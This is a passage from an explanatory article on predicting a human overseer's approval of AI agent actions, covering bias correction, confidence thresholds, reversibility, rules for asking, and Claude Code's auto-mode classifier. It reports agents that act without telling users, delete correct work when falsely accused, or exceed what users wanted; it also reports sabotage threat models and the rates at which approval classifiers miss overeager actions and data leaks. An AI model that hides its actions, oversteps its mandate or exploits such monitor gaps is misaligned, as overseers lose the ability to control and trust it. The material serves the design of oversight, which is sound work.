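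| Method | Estimated approval rate | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions without correction | 90% | 0.3 | None, because the estimate is biased |
| 200 human labels alone | 86% | 2.45 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86% | 2.0 | 300 |
| The same with the best weight λ | 86% | 1.9 | 330 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 86% | 3.0 | 130 |

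The estimate from uncorrected predictions has the smallest standard error, so reporting only the standard error would make the worst estimate look like the best.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ranking of the corrections in the table holds generally for large samples. Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the predictor is perfect, in which case the two are equally precise. For yes-or-no answers, no method that uses only the labels and predictions is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

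They also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena users. For each of three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, they kept a random 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 votes) and used AI judges for the rest. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the best λ, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity and specificity correction. A standard interval from the same human votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so even the best method gained nothing from these judges, whose J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

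Lee and colleagues found much the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone. Their formula implies that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to help, even in the most favorable case, when the true rate is 50%. At an approval rate of 86%, both must exceed 91%. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

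They prefer the older correction because it can stay accurate when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the agent takes on riskier work and the overseer's approval rate falls to 60%, while the predictor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The predictor would now approve about 76% of actions. If the team still relied on its old labels, prediction-powered inference would subtract 4 points and give 72%, while the sensitivity and specificity correction would give the correct 60%.

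The correction works only if the error rates stay the same, and riskier work may well involve refusals that are harder for the predictor to recognize. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when the error rates change. AI judges graded answers by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates once and used them for both models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's raw grades were less wrong, putting Gemma 13 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

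Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports results from an AI judge give the sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and say whether the models share one set of human labels. A large difference in J is a reason not to share labels, but sharing can also be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than Mistral Large, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still moved Mistral Large's estimate further from the truth, from 4.6 points behind Gemma to 8.9. A team that retrains its agent faces the same problem, because the predictor may be worse at catching the new version's mistakes. The team should therefore collect new labels on the new version's actions.

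Some decisions need only a yes or no, such as whether an agent's failure rate is below an agreed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a test for this from a judge's error rates, measured on a small set of human labels. The test limits the chance of certifying a system that should fail and allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

### Trusting only the confident predictions

A corrected approval rate can be accurate even when the predictor is wrong about most of the cases that matter. Prediction-powered inference adjusts for the difference between the 12 wrong approvals and the 4 wrong refusals. If the predictor had wrongly approved all 28 actions that the overseer refused, and wrongly refused 28 that the overseer approved, the errors would cancel and the correction would be zero. An agent that acts on individual predictions therefore also needs to know which ones it can rely on.

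*Selective prediction* means using the predictor's answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, and sending the other cases to someone else. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set the threshold so that the accepted answers come with a guarantee:

1. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, such as 5%, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as 10%.
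2. Starting with a very high threshold, the procedure counts how many human-labeled cases lie above it and how often the predictor disagrees with people on those.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate that would still produce so few disagreements at least 10% of the time.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step for as long as the bound stays within the limit, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

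Suppose the predictor's confidence is above a high threshold on 120 of the 200 audited cases, and it disagrees with the overseer on 2 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 1.7% and its upper bound is 4.4%, so this threshold meets a limit of 5%. A lower threshold would include 150 cases with 5 disagreements. The observed rate would be 3.3%, but the upper bound would be 6.1%, so the procedure keeps the higher threshold. The predictor would then answer about 60% of future cases, and the overseer or a stronger model would have to judge the rest.

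If a team repeated the procedure many times with new labels, at least 90% of the thresholds would keep the true disagreement rate within the limit. Jung and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting datasets 1,000 times and setting the thresholds with 500 human-labeled comparisons each time. They used several models in sequence, starting with a cheap one and passing each doubtful case to a stronger one.

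| Comparisons | Target agreement with people | Share of cases the models answered | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 on its own agreed with people in about 78% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. Choosing the threshold by the observed disagreement rate, rather than by an upper bound on that rate, met the 85% agreement target with GPT-4 in only 54% of trials.

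The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the predictor then answers few cases. GPT-4's own probabilities were overconfident, so Jung and colleagues asked it to judge each case five times. Each time, the prompt included five example judgments chosen to imitate a different person. They used the average of the five results as the confidence score. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its agreement with people from 22 points to under 10.

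Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) argue in *SCOPE* that upper bounds of this kind reject too many good answers. Their method scores each accepted case as −α if the predictor was right and 1 − α if it was wrong, where α is the acceptable error rate. It then picks the loosest threshold with a total score of −1 or lower. With α at 5%, the 150 cases with 5 disagreements total 5 − 0.05 × 150 = −2.5, so this method accepts the threshold that the earlier one rejected. Accepting all 200 cases would give 16 − 0.05 × 200 = 6, which is too high. The predictor would therefore answer 75% of cases instead of 60%, but with a weaker guarantee. The error rate stays within the limit on average over many possible sets of labels, but any one set may produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. A company that sets up an approval predictor once and leaves it running probably needs the upper bound's stronger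 guarantee.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends doubtful cases to a second method of evaluation, and its guarantee still covers the answers accepted at either stage. This lets the system answer more cases than it could with one method.

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applied them to answers from another. The thresholds still met the target in over 90% of trials, with slightly fewer cases answered. That is encouraging, but an agent's new work may differ from its old work much more than these groups of chatbots differ from each other.

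The number of labels also limits how low the upper bound on the disagreement rate can be. Even if the predictor made no mistakes on the 200 cases, the bound would still be 1.1%. Lowering it to 1% requires at least 230 accepted cases with no disagreements.

A promise about agreement has the same weakness as the 92%. In the example, the predictor that approves everything would meet an 80% target while answering every case. A team can avoid this by applying the procedure only to predicted approvals and measuring how many of them are wrong. In the example, 12 of 180 predicted approvals were wrong, or 6.7%, with an upper bound of about 10%. If the team can accept only 5%, it has to raise the threshold for approval and send the rest to the overseer.

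### How well people agree with one another

Whether 92% is good depends on how often people agree with each other. If a second engineer judged the same 200 cases and matched the overseer on 186 (93%), the predictor would be about as good a substitute as a colleague. If the engineer matched the overseer on 198 (99%), the predictor would be a far worse substitute. Jung and colleagues found that the cases their models declined to answer were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of people chose the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the cases the models answered.

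Human disagreement limits how high measured agreement can be, and the limit depends on whose answers the team uses for comparison. Suppose three reviewers each give the team's settled answer 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two of them agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A predictor that always gave the settled answer would agree with one reviewer 90% of the time and with the majority of the three 97% of the time. It can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because it doesn't make their accidental errors.

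*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, the people who label data. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, case by case, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. Ties count in favor of both. Because the model is cheaper, it receives an allowance of 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against trained annotators and 20 against experts. The model passes if, with this allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests at once.

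A model's raw score means little without the human score for comparison. GPT-4o matched the majority answer in only 38% of cases when it had to name the relationship between two associated words, but it passed because two people choosing from 16 relationships agreed only 33% of the time. Mistral 7B matched the majority in 78% of judgments about restaurant reviews and failed because people agreed 86% of the time. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt. Performance also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on color but had trouble with shape.

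The basic test has a serious weakness when most answers are yes, because a predictor that approves everything can pass it. Suppose three reviewers each give the settled answer 95% of the time, and the settled answer is approval in 86% of cases. The predictor does at least as well as the left-out reviewer in 88% of cases, and the reviewer does at least as well as the predictor in 96%. The gap of 8 points is smaller than the lowest allowance, so the predictor passes if there are enough cases. A test of an approval predictor would need the modification for unbalanced labels that Calderon and colleagues describe.

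*AltRA-Test*, a successor from November 2026, compares a panel of human answers with the same panel after the model's answer has replaced one of them. It measures agreement within each panel with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. In the same example, the predictor that approves everything would lower alpha from 0.67 to 0.28 and clearly fail. The test also works when different people have judged different cases, as often happens with crowd workers or a large pool of reviewers.

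Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Using the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised the number to 95, though some of the increase may come from having more chances to pass. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. The paper recommends the test only where human agreement has an alpha of at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for a model to preserve. It also warns that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggests testing each group separately.

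Three people who spend half an hour on each of 100 cases need 150 hours, which is a lot of time for an agent that has only one overseer. Asking the overseer the same questions twice is a quicker check. If the overseer gives the same answer in only 46 of 50 repeated cases, the predictor's 92% already matches the overseer's agreement with their own earlier answers.

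## Deciding where predictions can stand in for the overseer

A predictor that agrees with the overseer 92% of the time may be good enough to decide how an agent names its temporary files, but far too unreliable to decide when the agent may delete a customer database. The accuracy required depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much harm one mistake does, and how many mistakes the agent can make before engineers retrain it.

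### When only the average matters

In a 2021 essay, Christiano called a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if the system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would come too late.

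The formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the agent makes.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the largest loss that any single decision can cause, assuming that the agent makes good decisions from then on.
- k, the latency, is the number of decisions the agent makes before engineers can retrain it on a new case.

The assumption about later decisions makes ρ depend on whether a mistake can be undone. If the agent moves a file to the wrong folder, a good next decision can move it back, and the loss is tiny. If the agent deletes the only copy, no later decision can recover it, and the loss is the file's full value.

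The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an agent that always acts as it should, within O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant times ρk√T. Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the agent makes more decisions. The table ignores the constant, sets ρ to 1, and uses the agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day.

| Latency k | After 10,000 decisions (1 day) | After 1,000,000 (100 days) | After 100,000,000 (27 years) |
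|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (retraining every 14 minutes) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 (every 2.4 hours) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 (daily) | 100 | 10 | 1 |

No decision can lose more than 1, so a bound of 1 or higher guarantees nothing. With daily retraining, this agent would have to work for more than 27 years before the bound fell below 1. Real agents may do much better, since the bound covers the worst case, but the table shows how much the bound depends on fast retraining.

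The bound comes from comparing histories in which a perfect agent takes over after the first decision, after the second, and so on. Each history differs from the next by the loss from a single decision, and these losses add up to the total shortfall. Training can therefore improve the decisions one at a time, on the cases that come up. If the company gives the agent a new kind of server to manage, the cases shift, and the agent may handle the server badly at first. But it loses at most about ρk before retraining on the new cases begins to correct it. Nobody has to prepare training examples for the server in advance.

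The proof relies on a known result about gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. The result holds for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. Christiano acknowledged this gap but expected neural networks to behave similarly, because the experiments he knew of were consistent with this.

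### What retraining cannot fix

The argument also assumes a perfect objective, one that gives every decision its true value. A common objection is that the agent never has to generalize far, because it trains on new cases as they arrive, but the reward model that scores those cases does. When the new server arrives, the reward model has to score the agent's work on it without having been trained on anything similar. If engineers retrain the agent every hour against a reward model that last received fresh answers a month ago, the agent will quickly learn the reward model's mistakes about the new server and keep them. The relevant latency therefore lasts until the overseer's own answers about the new cases have reached the predictor and, through it, the agent.

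Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for an imperfect training signal:

average loss per decision ≈ ρk/√T + ρε′

Here ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong once further training no longer helps. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 2%, the average loss is 0.12 after a million decisions and 0.03 after 100 million. More retraining against the same signal cannot bring the loss below 0.02.

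Buhl and her coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute also ask how many bad actions an agent would need to do unacceptable harm. In their example, an AI research agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. Developers then reset the data center. Since nobody knows which errors the training signal will miss, Buhl and her coauthors assume that every error is the most harmful one possible.

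Suppose each run contains 1,000 actions, of which an average of two (0.2%) are bad. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and the errors are independent, about 1 run in 20,000 will contain at least that many. If it takes only three, 32% of runs will. These estimates depend heavily on independence. An agent that makes no errors in four runs and ten in the fifth has the same average, but it could carry out the ten-step sabotage in every fifth run. Errors must also not add up across runs, so the developers reset the data center. Buhl and colleagues do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques, and they say it fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors are enough.

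Decisions that matter little individually can together end in disaster. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage in that world if people did not understand the steps. On a smaller scale, an agent could make 10,000 reasonable changes to a company's servers and leave a system that no engineer can repair. An overseer who judged the changes one at a time might approve them all. The overseer should therefore spend some time examining the accumulated result.

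### Whether a mistake can be undone

A user can usually notice a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step also limits which corrections are possible later. The harm from such a step therefore includes its later effects.

It is harder than it seems to say which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring things exactly:

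1. Someone has a complete record of the earlier state, such as a backup made before the action.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without needing another person to step in.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the agent deletes the old log files and an engineer restores them from a backup the next morning. The first two requirements hold. But if the billing system ran overnight without the files and sent customers the wrong invoices, the third does not, because restoring the files won't take back the invoices.

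Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read data to R4 for those that send content to outsiders. An action belongs in R1 if the earlier state can be restored exactly, and in R2 if restoring it leaves a limited difference that the responsible person accepts. Any action the system does not recognize goes into R4. *POLAR* (2026) instead gives each action a graded reversibility score, following earlier research in reinforcement learning.

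Undoing one change can also destroy another. When Waghmare and Sufi restored text files from saved copies, the files returned to their original state but lost edits someone else had made in the meantime. A method that merged the two versions kept those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, and did nothing if they overlapped with the agent's. People may also disagree about the classes. Sufi, with help from an AI system, rated 148 tools and matched the draft rating for only 75, and most of the ratings that differed were more cautious than the draft.

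Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time to undo it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that had only part of the relevant information, and some of them went ahead more readily when the action was reversible. In one test, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When an agent doesn't report what it did, the team depends on its audit. If an agent wrongly deletes one file a day, the overseer audits a random 2% of its decisions, and backups last 30 days, there is a 55% chance that the first deleted file's backup will expire before the audit finds any of the deletions.

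Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review them all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by AI agents, of which 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the agent with 10,000 decisions a day would take about 80 irreversible actions, which an overseer could judge in 80 minutes. However, Claude classified the calls by looking at one call at a time, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where version histories make many changes easy to reverse. An agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions much more often.

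Checking only irreversible actions can prevent much of the damage from poor judgment. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that a user had falsely accused of making a mistake. The agents often deleted or reversed correct work in response. The researchers added a gate that held back destructive actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This cut damaging corrections by about 72%, even though the agents still often confessed to mistakes they hadn't made.

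The reduction in questions is less certain. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the agent would have stopped to ask under different rules. In 29 runs, an attacker had misdirected the agent and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Under their rule, the agent would have asked about that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that required asking before any change. The 11 additional cases were caught because their rule treated retrieving a web page as a possible leak. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have asked 1,904 questions under their rule and 1,895 under the simpler one, so their rule improved safety but didn't save the overseer any time.

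A team can also change its tools so that fewer actions are irreversible, and arrange its workflow so that irreversible steps come last. Both changes make actions easier to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model cannot do this for an action that has already happened. If "delete" moves files to a trash folder for 60 days and outgoing emails wait an hour before they are sent, a predictor can safely make many more decisions.

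### A rule for asking

Once a team has a rough idea of the cost of a mistake, it can calculate when a question is worth the overseer's time. Suppose p is the chance that an action is bad, L is the loss if a bad action goes ahead, h is the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With a question, it is p × L × (1 − h), plus c. The agent should therefore ask when

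p × L × h > c

A predictor estimates the chance of approval, and p is one minus that estimate. The table shows how large p must be to justify asking a question that costs $1.

| Loss from a bad action | Reviewer catches every bad action | Reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20% | 40% |
| $50 | 2% | 4% |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

In the last row, the agent may skip the question only if the predictor is more than 99.98% sure that the action is fine. Few teams could show that this figure is accurate, since confirming an error rate below 0.02% takes more than 11,000 labeled cases with no mistakes. When a wrong action would do this much harm, it is simpler to ask the overseer every time.

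*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, suggests deciding whether to interrupt a person based on an action's reversibility, scope, cost and novelty, and on the agent's confidence. The formula includes most of the same factors. L is larger when an action is hard to reverse or affects other people, and for an unfamiliar action, p should usually be larger than the predictor's estimate.

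Questions are worth less when the reviewer often misses bad actions. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. With a reviewer like that, a question about a possible $50 loss is worth $1 only if the chance of a bad action is at least about 15%. People also catch fewer bad actions as they see more prompts, so each unnecessary question lowers the value of the next one.

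When h is low and L is high, asking may not be enough. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of causing a $10,000 loss and the reviewer catches half of harmful actions. The expected loss is still $200 after review. If the action would save only $20 of work, the agent should look for a safer way to do the job or leave it undone.

The cost c also changes from moment to moment. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modeled several agents that share one person and need information missing from their instructions. They counted the interruption, the time to answer and the delay to each task as separate costs. They proved that a policy that considers each task separately cannot always be best, because one agent's question may hold up another's. For example, if a $1 question delays an urgent repair by a minute and the delay costs $5, c is $6, and the threshold for a $50 loss rises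 from 2% to 12%.

An agent with other work to do may also do better to ask early, since the person can answer while the agent keeps working. The researchers' policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules. The model assumes people always answer correctly, so it doesn't account for careless reviewers.

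### When one mistake is too many

A company cannot absorb some losses, but the rule treats all losses as amounts to be added up and absorbed. Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Their 2017 Atari experiments with the Blocker, the network that took over from a human overseer, were an early attempt to prevent all such actions.

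They also tested whether a penalty could prevent catastrophes without a Blocker. In Pong, an agent received a large negative reward each time it entered the forbidden zone. It never learned to avoid the zone completely, because as it learned other things, it forgot how bad the zone was and had to enter it again to relearn. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking one catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting catastrophes when the researchers switched off learning and made it always choose its preferred action. Continual retraining, which protects an agent when the stakes are low, was a source of catastrophes here.

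In Pong, the Blocker worked just as well when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, an early version failed partly because of human labeling errors. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths.

All of these catastrophes were easy to avoid at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. The method would also have taken far too long in larger games. Saunders and his coauthors estimated that a person would have to watch Montezuma's Revenge for at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge.

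In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to find a predictor's failures before they happened. Their team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used a language model to continue short stories and a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They treated any injury that the classifier missed as a catastrophe. Contractors searched for such injuries, at first unaided and later with software that suggested which words to change, and the team added these examples to the training data.

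| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary test stories | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The classifier missed fewer than 0.1% of the injuries. Adversarial training did not improve that figure, but a test with two misses could hardly have shown an improvement. The low rate came mostly from an extremely strict threshold, which rejected any continuation with more than about a 0.2% predicted chance of injury. A story writer can discard a quarter of its harmless sentences because it can easily write more. If an approval predictor rejected a quarter of the harmless actions of an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day, and sent them to the overseer, it would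 raise about 2,500 false alarms a day, or 42 hours of review.

The team later concluded that its first announcement had been too positive. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the final classifier labeled more than 99% of the held-out examples written with the software as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. One researcher took only about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of injury. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize its attackers' style, and suggested retraining more often during the search and paying contractors to find the most obvious injuries instead of borderline ones.

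Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning guarantees concern the average mistake. But when a single mistake can be catastrophic and permanent, the total risk across all decisions has to approach zero. An agent whose chance of catastrophe averages 1 in 1,000 per decision will almost certainly cause one over a million decisions. To have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over those million decisions, it needs an average of about 1 in 100 million.

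Plaut and his coauthors let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current case. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent can do better by asking about unfamiliar cases and acting alone in familiar ones, provided that the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn by standard methods and that an action that is safe in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases. As the period grows longer, both the share of cases it asks about and its extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea to agents whose actions change the situations they face later.

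These results depend on which cases count as similar. The deletion that would break the billing system looks like any other log deletion unless the case description mentions the log's connection to billing.

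## Letting predicted approval decide an agent's actions at run time

Two kinds of system answer permission prompts in a user's place. One learns from the user's past choices and predicts what the user would choose next. The other applies written rules, together with whatever the user has asked for in the current session. If an agent proposes to delete old log files, the first kind looks for similar deletions the user has approved. The second checks whether the rules allow the agent to delete files it did not create, and whether the user asked for this deletion.

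### Learning from a person's past choices

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a predictor of the first kind for agents that share personal data with outside tools, for example by giving a passport number to a travel booking service. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant wanted to share, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it.

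The predictor combines two methods. In-context learning puts the person's earlier decisions into a language model's prompt, along with facts such as their age range and attitude to privacy, and the model predicts the next decision. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, finds people who have given similar answers and uses their answers to fill the gaps in the person's own. Unlike the language model, collaborative filtering cannot handle a kind of data that nobody has answered questions about. The predictor adds the most confident suggestions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt.

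The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants. Collaborative filtering alone was right in 83.3% of cases, in-context learning in 84.4%, and the combination in 85.1%. People had agreed to share in 5,244 of these cases, so a system that always shared would have been right in 69%. With no past decisions to learn from, the predictor was right in only 66.9%, but it did withhold most of the data that people wanted to withhold, while always sharing would have withheld none. Decisions from one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to 77.7%.

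When the predictor answered only if its confidence was above a strict threshold, it decided 25.9% of the requests, and its accuracy on those rose to 94.4%. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong, and leave 741 for the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would get about 149 wrong.

Answers to real requests would probably be harder to predict, because the test excluded every answer that applied to one occasion only. Participants had given a standing answer, "always" or "never", for only about 45% of the data that the tasks needed. Accuracy also varied widely between people and kinds of data. It was above 90% for about a third of participants but averaged 70% for the least predictable fifth. The predictor was right every time about hobbies but only 59% of the time about payment details. Most of its errors on payment details were refusals to share data that people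 had agreed to share, which is a nuisance but safer than sharing data that people wanted withheld.

General facts about a person are a poor substitute for past answers. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models the backgrounds and stated privacy attitudes of 1,000 real people from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models then predicted each person's choices, and the best model got 40.4% of them right. This can't be compared with the 66.9%, because most of the questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. But larger models and longer reasoning barely helped, and people's stated attitudes were often a poor guide because many people share data despite saying they worry about privacy.

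Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, applied the same idea to a programming agent. A small statistical model estimates whether the developer would approve each proposed action from 13 features, such as the size of the change, its sensitivity for security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. Depending on the estimate, the agent goes ahead, goes ahead and lists the action in a summary, or stops to ask. The model learns after every decision. In the usual method for a model of this type, each feature's weight changes by

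η × (answer − predicted chance of approval) × value of the feature

where the answer is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and η sets the size of the step. If the model predicted an 80% chance of approval, a refusal moves the weights four times as far as an approval does.

There is little evidence for Hedwig. In a test with 11 file changes and an invented cautious developer, an AI judge decided that four changes needed a check. Hedwig asked about six changes, including all four of these. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in the form of written rules, asked about only two of the four. For an invented permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

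### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention as they answer more prompts, which researchers call approval fatigue, and this is a serious problem for any predictor that copies a user's answers. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a predictor that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so a predictor trained on their answers to give the most likely one could approve every such command and still appear accurate.

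Training only on answers from early in a session would help little, since even then the testers refused just 17% of the dangerous commands. Refusals are more informative than approvals but scarce. At a 3% refusal rate, a user who answers 100 prompts a day refuses only three.

Approvals may be such weak evidence because people can stop paying attention to what they approve. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Others approved without reading because they had a deadline. These are self-reports, so the true shares may be higher. The researchers conclude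 that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as consent to the same action in the future.

Hedwig comes close to letting predicted approval decide an agent's actions. In its test, a developer who had approved at least 90% of past actions got fewer checks, and the average Claude Code user easily passes that mark. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A predictor trained on these choices would learn how impatient people are with prompts.

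Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a higher rate than for single commands. Closer attention doesn't explain all of the difference, since plans also leave more room for disagreement. Even so, a developer's response to a plan probably reveals more about what they want than another hundred approved commands would. A team fitting a predictor to its overseer could use plan reviews, corrections, and the considered answers from its audit, and give routine approvals little weight.

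### Written rules and stated intent

Claude Code's auto mode avoids the problem by not learning from past approvals. In Anthropic's original design, an action passes through up to three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions covered by a narrow rule that the user has written, such as permission to run the project's tests. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any shell command.
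2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them through version control.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Most actions therefore never reach the classifier. Users can also write rules that always block an action or always trigger a prompt, and in current versions these rules apply before the classifier runs.

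The classifier is a second language model that reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's written instructions. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also does not read tool results, which may contain text planted by an attacker. The classifier therefore lacks some context. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel a job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

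According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks some actions, such as sending confidential data outside the company, whatever the user says. It blocks a longer list of destructive or risky actions by default, but a written exception or an explicit request for the exact action can clear them. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

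An approval normally covers one action, unless the user makes clear that it is a standing one. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user withdraws it, even if the agent believes the reason for it no longer applies. The classifier infers which approvals and prohibitions are in force from the conversation each time, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any boundary that must never fail.

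However, an action can still cause harm when someone has consented to it. Suppose the engineer writes "delete last year's log files" without knowing that the billing system still reads one of them. The classifier also lacks this information, and it has good reason to approve the deletion because the request names it.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier's first stage outputs yes or no without reasoning and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data.

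| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

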